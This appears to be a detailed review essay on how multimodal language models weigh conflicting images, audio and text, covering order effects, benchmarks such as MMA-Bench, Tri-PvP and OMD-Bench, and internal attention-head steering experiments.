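If a test always puts the picture first and the text second, a preference for text and a preference for whatever comes last produce the same result. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two preferences by using two versions of each prompt. The first version opens with an instruction to answer from the attachment, meaning the image or recording, and mentions that there is also a description. The two sources come next, then the question and two possible answers. The second version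 swaps the two sources and keeps everything else in place. The researchers also ran each version with the two answers in both orders.

The study used 240 images from each of two photo collections, GQA and VQAv2, and 240 recordings from each of two collections of spoken requests, Fluent Speech Commands and SLURP. Three models received the images and three received the recordings. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the image or recording when the text contradicted it, alongside the score from the image or recording alone.

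| Model | Data | Attachment alone | Attachment first | Attachment last | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GQA | 91.5 | 28.3 | 45.0 | +16.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | GQA | 89.6 | 41.0 | 67.7 | +26.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | GQA | 91.5 | 23.5 | 35.6 | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VQAv2 | 99.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 | +15.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | VQAv2 | 97.5 | 66.9 | 95.0 | +28.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | VQAv2 | 97.1 | 61.7 | 75.8 | +14.2 |
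| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Fluent | 98.1 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Fluent | 99.4 | 42.7 | 53.8 | +11.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Fluent | 97.9 | 27.3 | 53.3 | +26.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | SLURP | 89.2 | 6.0 | 31.3 | +25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | SLURP | 91.0 | 19.4 | 29.2 | +9.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | SLURP | 88.3 | 15.0 | 29.2 | +14.2 |

In all twelve pairs of model and dataset, putting the attachment last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 points. With this order, Idefics3 scored only 2.5 points lower on VQAv2 with misleading text than with the image alone. Qwen2-Audio still scored 58 points lower on SLURP with misleading text than with the audio alone, so order is not the only factor.

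To check whether order might shift answers for reasons unrelated to conflict, Li and colleagues repeated the swap with text that had no bearing on either answer. The share of answers matching the attachment changed by -2.1 to +5.8 points. After subtracting that change for each pair, 9.4 to 28.8 points of the original effect remained. When the text agreed with the attachment, order usually made almost no difference.

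The evidence is mixed on whether models simply favour the last thing they read. When the researchers removed the image and gave the models two contradictory descriptions instead, swapping their order changed the answers by between -11.4 and +55.6 points, depending on the model and the data. The researchers list recency among the explanations they rule out, but in the same passage they allow that it may contribute, which seems the better reading of those numbers.

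A firmer instruction didn't remove the order effect either. With an added instruction to prioritize the image in any conflict, the effect in the vision models was 89% to 145% of its original size. The instruction may still have helped, because it could have raised the image's share in both orders without changing the difference between them.

This is awkward for developers who build software on these models, because they may never have chosen the order of sources in a prompt. That order often depends on a search ranking or on which tool returned its result first.

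### Why an earlier test found the opposite

Deng and colleagues had also tested order in Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, and found that it followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues first reproduced that result on a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With the original prompt and 1,000 of the everyday photographs, putting the image last lowered the model's accuracy with false text from 42.6% to 28.9%.

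The original prompt, however, kept the description in the same block as the task statement and the warning about errors. Swapping the image and the description therefore moved these instructions too, so the model read the warning before the picture in one order and after it in the other. The comparison couldn't show whether the position of the description or the position of the instructions mattered.

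The researchers then kept the original task statement and warning but always placed them before the two sources. Under the old arrangement, moving the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points. With the instructions fixed at the start, the same move raised that share by 9.5 points on the same examples, so moving the instructions was enough to reverse the conclusion.

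The number of examples in that last comparison is uncertain. The main text suggests that it used 807 examples that the model could answer correctly from either source alone, while a caption describes it as exploratory work on 20. The reported rates fit the larger set better, because with only 20 examples each answer would change the rate by 5 percentage points. In a separate run on the 807 examples, with no warning and two answers to choose from, the share of answers that matched the image also rose when the image came last, from 14.9% to 32.6%. Both runs used one small model, so they support a criticism of the earlier prompt more strongly than a claim about models in general.

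This correction to the claim about order doesn't change the other findings in *Words or Vision*, including that false text made several models perform much worse.

The same question applies to the speech results, because MCR-Bench, the benchmark of sounds and written descriptions on which Qwen2-Audio had scored 1.5%, always put the recording before the text. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 items from each of its three tasks in both orders, keeping the benchmark's original warning. The table gives percentage accuracy with contradictory text.

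| Task | Recording first | Recording last |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| Emotion in speech | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| Vocal sounds such as coughs | 12.7 | 64.0 |

The gains average 27.8 points, or 24.6 with a plainer prompt that has no warning. So part of what looked like near-total dependence on text came from the order of the inputs, especially for vocal sounds. On everyday sounds, though, four in five answers were still wrong with the recording in the better position. Billa's ratios also cover only the recording-first order, and Cho and colleagues had already found that order matters for Qwen2-Audio.

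### The same passage as text and as a picture

In all of these image tests, the text and the image differ in more than their format. A sentence about broccoli names the vegetable, while the photograph only shows it. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed that difference by giving 13 models the same passage either as ordinary text or as an image of black text on a white background.

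They began with a conflict between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge. Each model first answered a question five times without any passage, and the researchers kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer. The external-source following rate, EFR, is the share of questions on which three further replies all gave the passage's answer. The image-over-text gap compares the rates for the two formats:

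$$G = 100 \times \frac{\text{EFR}_{\text{image}} - \text{EFR}_{\text{text}}}{\text{EFR}_{\text{image}} + \text{EFR}_{\text{text}}}.$$

A gap of zero means the format made no difference. A gap of +100 means the model followed the passage only when it was an image, and -100 means only when it was text.

On ConflictQA, one of two sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +42.9 and GPT-5.4 a gap of +15.3. These figures are hard to interpret because the formula involves division, but Lee and colleagues also report the plain differences between the rates, so the rates can be calculated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer on about 53% of the questions when given an image and 21% when given text. For GPT-5.4, the rates were about 41% and 30%. On the other set, NQ-Swap, the gaps were +22.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +3.8 for GPT-5.4.

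This is a preference for images, the opposite of what *Words or Vision* would suggest. It isn't necessarily good, since many of the passages were false and a model with correct knowledge should have resisted them. The study doesn't explain why these models resisted typed passages more. Developers may have trained them to question false claims more in text than in images. Most of the open models had gaps close to zero, and the two LLaVA models leaned towards text.

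The second experiment is closer to the paired swap. The model got two passages, one as text and one as an image, that supported two different wrong answers, while its own knowledge supported the correct answer. The researchers averaged over which passage appeared in which format, so neither format had the more persuasive passages. The table gives the gap for six of the models, and "one passage" refers to the first experiment.

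| Model | ConflictQA, one passage | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, image last | NQ-Swap, one passage | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, image last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +42.9 | +79.4 | +84.6 | +22.6 | +4.3 | +19.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.3 | +1.8 | +63.4 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | +9.8 | +4.4 | -19.1 | -14.7 | +6.9 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | +1.6 | -38.2 | +79.3 | +13.0 | -55.5 | +10.9 |
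| InternVL3-38B | +0.5 | -21.3 | +84.9 | +8.5 | -40.0 | +42.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | -5.3 | -81.6 | -85.7 | -9.8 | -31.4 | -43.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 leaned towards the image in both orders, though GPT-5.4's lean on ConflictQA was tiny when the image came first. LLaVA leaned towards text in both. For 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap, the gap changed sign with the order, which means that the model favoured text in one order and the image in the other. (The second count may be 7, because the paper's tables give opposite signs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-Swap with the image first.)

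In 12 of the 14 sign changes that Lee and colleagues count, the model favoured whichever source came last, so calling the preferred format "essentially arbitrary", as they do, slightly overstates the case. One of the two exceptions, OmniVinci on NQ-Swap, had gaps within one point of zero. The paired swap with photographs and speech showed the same preference for the last source.

However, position alone can't explain this. When both passages were text, or both were images, the corresponding gap never exceeded about 20 in either direction. Order seems to matter most when the formats differ. It also matters more when the passages themselves differ more. The gaps are generally much larger on ConflictQA, which uses separately written passages, than on NQ-Swap, which changes only the name of the answer in a passage.

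The way a model's software prepares an image can matter as much as the model. LLaVA cuts images into small squares of fixed size. When the researchers prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL in the same way, its gap on NQ-Swap for a single passage went from +9.7 to -37.2, close to LLaVA's -34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images in Qwen's way barely changed LLaVA's result. Small print may have become harder for Qwen to read, in which case its result reflects legibility more than preference. Testing how well Qwen could read the passages after the change would settle this.

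Telling models to consider both the textual and the visual evidence didn't reliably make them more balanced. With the image first, this instruction raised GPT-5.4's gap on ConflictQA from +1.8 to +71.3. The same instruction moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap closer to zero in both orders.

### Writing inside the picture

Writing inside an image can also contradict what the image shows. The best-known examples come from 2021 and involve CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. People use it to classify a picture by comparing the scores for several captions. When OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

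The mistake makes sense given CLIP's training on pictures and captions from the internet, where a picture with "iPod" written in it very often has a caption about an iPod. Reading the label therefore helps CLIP guess the caption, even though it is a bad way to identify the fruit. Which source the model should rely on also depends on the question. "iPod" is correct if the user asks what the label says, but not if they ask what the object is.

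The apple and the word both went through the same image encoder, so a preference for text input over image input can't explain the error. It looks more like the errors open audio models made when spoken false claims were mixed into recordings of sounds, where everything arrived as audio.

The evidence for recent models is thin. *Multimodal Channel Disagreement* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a 2026 radiology study in which legible text inside the image could override what the image showed. From this second-hand description, we can't tell how often the problem occurs or which current products it affects. The appearance of the text can also matter. In the text-as-image study, Lee and colleagues coloured only the words that contained the answer, in red or on a yellow background. The gap changed much more than when they coloured the whole passage, although a person would have read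 the same words either way.

### What "text bias" can mean

A paired swap separates a model's preference for the attachment from the effect of position. Let $f$ be the share of answers that follow the attachment when it comes first, and $l$ the share when it comes last. The average $(f + l)/2$ measures the preference, and the difference $l - f$ measures the effect of position. For Qwen2.5-VL on GQA, the average is 36.7% and the difference is 16.7 percentage points.

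By that measure, eight of the twelve pairs that Li and colleagues tested show text bias. Their average is below 50%, so the models followed the text more often than the attachment, even though the prompt asked for an answer from the attachment. An inability to see or hear doesn't explain this, since the same models scored 88% to 99% from the attachment alone.

But the average for Qwen2.5-VL on the VQAv2 photographs is 77.5%, more than twice its value on GQA. With the same prompt, the model mostly follows the text on one set of photographs and mostly follows the image on the other. A single percentage therefore can't describe the model's behavior in general, and a comparison between two models means little unless both were tested on the same items in both orders.

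The bias may be towards language in any form rather than typed text in particular, as the tests with spoken claims also suggested. Many of these models favoured typed descriptions over photographs, but typed passages had no general advantage over pictures of typed passages. The studies differ too much in their models and questions to prove that the bias is this broad. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same false claim as a typed sentence, as a picture of that sentence and as a drawing of the object.

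The newest proprietary models in this evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, both tended to favour the image over the text. The images were pictures of printed passages, though, so this is very weak evidence of how the models would handle a photograph of green peppers with a sentence about broccoli.

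## When the sound contradicts the picture

A video can contradict itself without any text, as when a church bell swings on screen while a dog barks on the soundtrack. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, November 2025) introduced MMA-Bench, a benchmark that tests how models handle such clips.

The researchers started with about 20,000 YouTube clips, most of them ten seconds long, from AudioSet, a collection that labels the sounds in each clip. They kept 658 in which the source of the sound is clearly visible and no other sound competes with it. They then made a mismatched copy of each clip by replacing its soundtrack with one from another category. For every clip, a model answers one question about what the video shows and one about what it sounds like, choosing each answer from a list of categories.

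The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | Picture question, matching sound | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, matching sound | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.7 | 91.9 | 57.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
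| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |

With swapped soundtracks, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT, an early open model, got almost every sound question wrong, but their accuracy on the picture questions hardly changed. Guessing among the benchmark's 49 categories would be right about 2% of the time. PandaGPT could barely do either task to begin with, so Flash-Lite's result is more informative. Unlike those two, Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 also lost accuracy on the picture questions, by 18 and 20 points, so the wrong sound affected what they reported seeing.

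Accuracy on the sound questions drops both because the model loses a matching picture that helped it and because it gets a mismatched one that misleads it. Chen and colleagues also blacked out the video, which gives the single-input accuracy for sound. Qwen3-Omni named 44.7% of the sounds that way, so about 13 points of its 43-point drop come from losing the helpful picture and 30 from gaining the misleading one. Qwen2.5-Omni named 33.7% with a black screen, and most of its drop comes from losing the helpful picture (about 13 points, compared with 9 from the misleading one).

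### Answering about sound from the picture

Models often answer from the picture even when there is no sound. When Chen and colleagues replaced the soundtracks with silence and asked what the sound was, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the original clip's category 54.4% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 91.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.6%. (The paper's main text gives 46.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 59.2% for Flash-Lite in silence, but its tables list those figures as the scores with matching sound.) A model shown a dog can reasonably guess "dog", and the question offered no way to answer that there was no sound. Adding the option "None of the above" made little difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it for 1.1% of the silent clips and Qwen2.5-Omni for 9.9%.

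Answering from the picture inflates scores on ordinary benchmarks. Most tests of audio-visual understanding use clips with their original sound, so a model can answer a question about barking by seeing the dog. A model that can't process sound might still do well, and developers could take its score as evidence of hearing. Running the same questions with the sound off would show how much of the score the picture can account for, and swapping the soundtrack would show whether the model uses the sound when it conflicts with the picture.

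All three of these models did better with no sound than with the correct sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 35 points. The sound must have changed many of Gemini's answers, mostly for the worse, because removing it would have made no difference if the model ignored it. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign that vision dominates the models' decisions, but a more likely explanation is that Gemini tries to name the sound when there is one, often fails, and relies on the picture when there is none. In their appendix, they also suspect weak audio processing more than a preference for vision. *AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance across 28 omni-modal models, most of which did better on tasks that depend mainly on vision than on tasks that depend mainly on hearing.

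### False captions and retraining

Chen and colleagues also tested text, by putting a short false caption such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." before the question while the picture and sound agreed. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on the picture questions and from 46.6% to 12.0% on the sound questions. A false soundtrack had reduced accuracy less, to 58.7% and 25.2%.

The caption had little effect on the stronger models when the question was about the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.9 points and Qwen3-Omni lost 0.6, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 16.9. Every model's score fell substantially on the sound questions. The paper's slogan "Text triumphs" therefore describes the results for the sound questions and the weaker models, but not the best models' answers about a clear picture.

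The researchers then retrained Qwen2.5-Omni with LoRA on 1,207 clips with matching sound, plus ten mismatched versions of each. They used both questions for every clip. Accuracy on mismatched clips rose from 58.7% to 94.4% for the picture and from 25.2% to 79.8% for the sound.

Much of the gain for sound came from better recognition. With a black screen, the retrained model named 82.5% of the sounds, up from 33.7%, and a misleading picture now lowered that score by less than 3 points. Some of the improvement went beyond learning AudioSet's labels, since accuracy on mismatched sounds still rose from 24.6% to 55.1% when the researchers trained on half of the categories and tested on the other half.

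With false captions, the retrained model still got only 28.6% of the sound questions right, compared with 91.9% of the picture questions. Asking it to think step by step also undid part of the training, lowering its accuracy on mismatched sounds from 79.8% to 55.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model first describes what it sees, and that this description then influences its answer about the sound.

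The tests with missing inputs are harder to interpret. When "None of the above" was available, the retrained model chose it for 90.3% of the picture questions with a black screen but never for silent clips. The researchers conclude that the model still infers the sound from the picture. Their other results don't fit this conclusion well, because without that option the retrained model gave the visible object's sound for only 16.2% of the silent clips, down from 54.4% before retraining. It seems to have largely stopped guessing from the picture and started naming sounds that nothing in the clip supports.

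The training also didn't teach the model to recognize when sound and picture disagree, though the model did learn which one to answer from. On a separate benchmark for judging whether sound and picture belong together, it scored 49.6% both before and after training, about what guessing would give.

### Three sources with an equal claim

MMA-Bench tells the model which source to use, but Tri-PvP, released in September 2026, presents three conflicting sources without saying which to use. Tri-PvP also varies the form of the evidence separately from the modality, whereas comparing photographs with sentences changes both at once.

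Piao and colleagues call a photograph of a dog or a recording of its bark perceptual evidence, because each presents the thing directly to the senses. Propositional evidence is a statement that can be true or false, such as a voice saying "there is a dog" or a picture of that sentence on a white background. Written text is always propositional. The researchers made 2,000 sets of three conflicting labels, covering animals, emotions, environments and music. They presented each set in four versions, pairing either a photograph or a picture of a written statement with either a recorded sound or a spoken statement.

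The five models and four versions make 20 combinations. In 18 of them, the image was the most common single basis for the answer, often accounting for more than 60% of replies. Both exceptions came from Qwen2.5-Omni with written-out images. Sound was the least followed source in 18 combinations, usually accounting for less than 10% of replies. Both exceptions came from Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, with spoken claims.

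In those runs, the image always came first, then the sound, then the text. For two of the models, Piao and colleagues repeated the test in all six orders. The table gives the average percentage of replies that followed each source alone, and the percentage that acknowledged the conflict or listed the contents of all three.

| Model | Replies | Photograph and recording | Photograph and spoken claim | Written-out image and recording | Written-out image and spoken claim |
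|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Followed the image | 56.2 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Followed the sound | 3.2 | 7.8 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Followed the text | 24.8 | 8.3 | 21.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Acknowledged or listed all | 8.6 | 26.6 | 34.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 | Followed the image | 63.1 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 4 | Followed the sound | 0.9 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
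| Gemma 4 | Followed the text | 22.9 | 16.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 4 | Acknowledged or listed all | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |

Both models followed photographs more than images of text, and they followed a voice making a claim more than a recording of the thing itself. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because image encoders learn mostly from pictures of things, while many audio encoders start out as speech recognizers. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

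The near-zero figures for recordings may reflect a failure to recognize the sounds rather than a preference for other sources. People checked that each recording was clear, but a model may still not recognize it, and Qwen2.5-Omni had named only a third of the sounds in MMA-Bench with the screen black. The versions with a written-out image and a spoken claim are better evidence of preference, because all three sources carry the same kind of simple sentence and current models generally recognize clear speech well. Sound still had the least influence on both models. It had nearly as much influence as text on Qwen2.5-Omni and about half as much as text on Gemma 4.

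Order could still considerably change how often a model followed the image. With a written-out image and a spoken claim, Gemma 4 followed the image in 75.9% of replies when the image came first and in 17.4% when it came between the other two parts of the prompt. When the image came first, Gemma 4 followed written-out images more often than photographs, although on average across orders it followed photographs more often.

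When all the evidence took the form of sentences, the models were also most likely to acknowledge the conflict or list everything. In the original order, Qwen2.5-Omni did so in 60.1% of replies, but Qwen3-Omni did in only 1.5%. Three short sentences may be easier to compare, or to repeat, than a photograph, a bark and a sentence.

### When models should decline to answer

Tri-PvP counts acknowledging the conflict as the right response, but it doesn't measure how confident the models were. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (March 2026) tested both confidence and abstention in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*. Each item in their benchmark, OMD-Bench, starts with a video, a sound and a written description of the same subject, such as someone playing a guitar. They then replaced none, one, two or all three of these with material about other subjects. The questions, such as how many strings the instrument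 has, require some knowledge as well as recognition. The options are the right answer for the original subject, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and abstaining.

The table shows the percentage of items on which human annotators judged abstention correct, and the percentage on which each of four models, out of the ten, abstained. It covers the half of the benchmark with AI-generated video and sound. The results with real recordings were similar.

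| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

All the models abstained more often as the number of replacements rose, so they responded to the disagreement to some extent. But with three replacements, no model abstained as often as it should have, and VideoLLaMA2 nearly always answered. With one replacement, two sources still agree, so abstaining is hard to defend, yet Gemini 2.0 abstained on 18.2% of items.

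Al Nazi and colleagues also make the debatable claim that models abstain too much when two sources have been replaced. The researchers chose each replacement at random from 26 other subjects, so the three sources nearly always show three different things, much as in Tri-PvP, and nothing in them marks one as the original. The annotators could still settle on an answer, probably because only the original source supported one of the options. If so, the options reveal which source to use. When the researchers removed the options for two Qwen3-Omni models, accuracy fell by more than 60 points on these items, compared with 25 points on the intact ones. In ordinary use, where nobody supplies a list of answers, declining to answer would often be sensible.

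The models' confidence, measured as the probability a model assigned to the option it chose, barely changed with the evidence. When all three sources were replaced, Gemini 2.5's average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%, while its accuracy, which includes correct abstentions, fell from 96.5% to 60.0%. Qwen3-Omni Instruct's confidence dropped further, from 94.9% to 80.5%, although the two models' figures come from different methods and aren't directly comparable.

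Asking the models to reason step by step raised confidence to nearly 100% for six of the eight models with available data, however many sources the researchers had replaced. This may partly be an artefact, because once a model has written out an argument for an answer, it assigns a high probability to the matching option whether or not the argument is any good. But the reasoning also changed behavior. Gemini 2.0's abstention rate with three replaced sources fell from 81.4% to 50.8%, while its accuracy on intact items rose from 89.8% to 95.6%.

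### Why text wins in some tests and pictures in others

In OMD-Bench, models relied most on text. Replacing only the description lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 points and replacing only the sound had almost no effect. In Tri-PvP, models mostly followed the image. *Beyond Text-Dominance* also reports that most of ten omni-modal models prefer vision, unlike earlier vision-language models.

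These results agree that models usually follow sound least. They conflict only over whether text or images come first, and differences between models can't fully explain that, because both patterns appear in Qwen2.5-Omni. In MMA-Bench, a one-word false caption made it fail about half of the picture questions it would otherwise have got right. In Tri-PvP, where the text came with a photograph and a recording, it followed the image more than twice as often as the text.

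The instructions and the form of the text probably account for much of this difference. In MMA-Bench, the caption is presented as a description of the video, and the word it uses can also appear in the list of answers. The text in Tri-PvP is a sentence such as "A cat is involved here", which isn't presented as a description of the image, and the model has no list of answers to choose from. MMA-Bench also instructs the model to use either the picture or the sound, so a drop in accuracy shows that the text interfered, but not that the model prefers text when it is free to choose.

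OMD-Bench gives text another advantage because its descriptions are passages rather than single sentences. People recognized the subjects about equally well from each source, at 93% to 95%, but when only one source was intact, the models' accuracy averaged 79.6% with text, 68.7% with video and 36.4% with sound. Replacing a source that a model could hardly use makes little difference. Al Nazi and colleagues say that the text dominance they found probably reflects the richness of their passages as well as a bias towards language.

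The order of the sources also matters. The caption in MMA-Bench comes directly before the question, and text in that position often had an advantage in the tests with photographs. But order can't explain Qwen2.5-Omni's preference for images in Tri-PvP. The model tended to favour whatever came last, but the image still led the text when the researchers averaged over all six orders.

Newer models seem to resist text better when the picture is clear. False captions barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni on the picture questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tended to favour passages shown as images over typed ones. The contrast between omni-modal and older vision-language models doesn't establish that learning to process sound causes a preference for vision, because the newer models also differ in their training data, size and image encoders. The resistance has so far been limited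 to pictures. On the sound questions in MMA-Bench, a false caption still hurt every model's performance.

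## How the choice is made inside the model

When a model ignores a picture or recording, that input might have reached the language model in an unusable form, or it might have arrived intact and then had too little effect on the answer. Comparing the model's inputs with its answers can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers read its internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

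### What blurring the image does

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four open vision-language models the photographs and false descriptions from MC². They also had a language model rewrite each description to match the photograph. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Image alone, correct | True text added, correct | False text added, image's answer | False text added, text's answer |
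|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.40 | 94.50 | 47.25 | 42.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.35 | 94.45 | 32.70 | 55.25 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.80 | 95.85 | 33.45 | 54.55 |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.50 | 93.95 | 30.10 | 56.75 |

These models scored lower from the image alone than the models Zhang and colleagues had tested on the same photographs, probably because they wrote short answers in their own words, while the earlier models chose between two options.

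The researchers then blurred the photographs for Qwen3-VL at three strengths.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original | Light blur | Medium blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone, correct | 85.40 | 84.10 | 77.35 | 65.10 |
| False text added, image's answer | 47.25 | 40.00 | 14.10 | 3.20 |
| False text added, text's answer | 42.20 | 49.25 | 73.95 | 84.65 |

When the picture was heavily blurred, the model could still answer about two thirds of the questions from it, but it almost never gave the picture's answer when the text contradicted it.

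Such a steep fall doesn't require a large change inside the model. Pan and colleagues measure its leaning by the answer margin,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{image answer}) - \log p(\text{text answer}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Suppose the image's answer has a probability of 0.40 and the text's answer 0.36. The margin is about +0.11, and a model that gives its most probable answer follows the image. If blur changes the probabilities to 0.34 and 0.42, the margin becomes -0.21 and the model follows the text. When many questions have margins near zero, a little blur can reverse a lot of answers.

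A model can sensibly rely more on the text as the picture gets worse, but its answer doesn't show the user how close the choice was between what the text said and what the picture showed.

### Heads that move the answer

Attention runs in parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. Qwen3-VL has more than 1,000 heads. Pan and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that affect the choice between image and text. This method copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another.

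They ran each example three times, with both sources, with only the image and with only the text. In each run they saved every head's output at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. They then repeated the run with both sources, but replaced one head's output with the one from the image-only run, and recorded how far the margin rose. Call this rise $C_V$. They did the same with the text-only run and recorded how far the margin fell, $C_T$. A head's score is the average over examples of

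$$\min\big(\max(0, C_V),\ \max(0, C_T)\big).$$

A head that raises the margin by 0.4 in the first test and lowers it by 0.1 in the second scores 0.1 on that example, and a head that works in only one direction scores zero. The researchers call the 30 highest-scoring heads arbitration heads, and ten examples were enough to find them.

To steer a model, they changed the attention scores in those 30 heads. If a head gives token $j$ the score $a_j$, its attention weight is proportional to $e^{a_j}$. The intervention changes the score to

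$$a_j' = a_j \pm 30\,c,$$

with a plus for tokens from the designated source and a minus for tokens from the other. Here $c$ is the head's own score divided by the highest score among the 30. For the top head, $c$ is about 1, so the designated source's weight grows relative to the other's by a factor of $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. That head then takes practically nothing from the other source. Even a head with a tenth of the top score shifts the ratio by a factor of about 400. Pan and colleagues describe the method as preserving access to both sources, but in the strongest heads this is hardly true. The other source still reaches the answer through the heads they leave alone.

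The next table compares the effect of steering with that of an instruction to answer from the image, again on MC² with false text. The last column gives the share of answers that matched the text when the researchers steered towards the text.

| Model | No intervention | Instruction | Steered to image | Steered to text, text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.25 | 61.10 | 79.50 | 86.75 |
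| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.70 | 48.75 | 59.80 | 80.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.45 | 38.80 | 60.95 | 84.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.10 | 41.90 | 51.70 | 86.00 |

Steering was more effective than the instruction for every model. It recovered 85% of the accuracy lost to the false text in Qwen3-VL, but only 41% to 52% in the other three. Steering towards the text worked better, with results close to the models' scores when they were given only the text.

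The choice of heads matters. Steering 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL left the image's share at 47.50%, and steering random heads from the same layers as the chosen 30 raised it only to 54.75%. But steering every head raised it to 77.10%, nearly as much as steering the chosen 30. These experiments are causal evidence that steering the chosen heads is enough to change the answer, but they don't show that the model normally settles conflicts there.

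Steering the heads found on MC² also changed which source the models followed on other datasets. One of these, MMCD, pairs simple coloured shapes with false captions, such as a black star described as green. Without steering, Qwen3-VL followed the picture on 93.1% of these items and Qwen2.5-VL on only 6.9%. Steering could make both models follow either the picture or the caption on 100% of items. Asking the models to think step by step lowered Qwen3-VL's rate of following the picture to 37.9% and raised Qwen2.5-VL's to 79.1%, so it is a poor way to control which source a model follows. Steering was less complete on CorrelationQA, which pairs written riddles with misleading pictures. There it raised the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that followed the picture from 20.1% to 46.9%.

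Steering made Qwen3-VL about 19% slower per answer and LLaVA-OneVision about 42% slower. It also requires access to a model's internals, which companies don't normally give for closed models.

A bigger limit is that someone has to specify which source the model should follow. If the developer already knows that, removing the other source is simpler and gave Qwen3-VL a higher score than steering did (85.40% against 79.50%). But removing the text also loses the help it gives when it is true, which was worth 9 to 11 points in the first table. Pan and colleagues therefore added a version that steers strongly only when the model's image-only and text-only predictions look different, which requires running the model on each source separately first. On the 200 pairs they used to set its threshold, this version correctly classified 83% of the conflicting inputs and 74% of the aligned ones.

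### Where speech loses its influence

Cho and colleagues asked a similar question about Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox by looking for circuits, which are sets of heads and neurons that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. In Qwen2-Audio, the circuits for text and speech hardly overlapped at the positions that held the transcript and the recording. They overlapped heavily at the question and answer positions, where the researchers could swap parts of one circuit for parts of the other with little loss. Ultravox's circuits already overlapped considerably at the transcript and recording positions.

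The researchers then disabled one circuit at a time by replacing its activations with average values. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched the recording when the inputs conflicted over an adjective.

| Model | Intact | Text circuit disabled | Audio circuit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33 | 82 | 13 |
| Ultravox | 37 | 92 | 4 |

So the models had usable information from the recording even when they answered from the text. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text circuit suppresses the audio, but their experiment doesn't establish that. Disabling the text circuit would produce the same jump if each source only added support for its own answer and the text added more. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring whether the audio circuit itself contributes less when the text is present.

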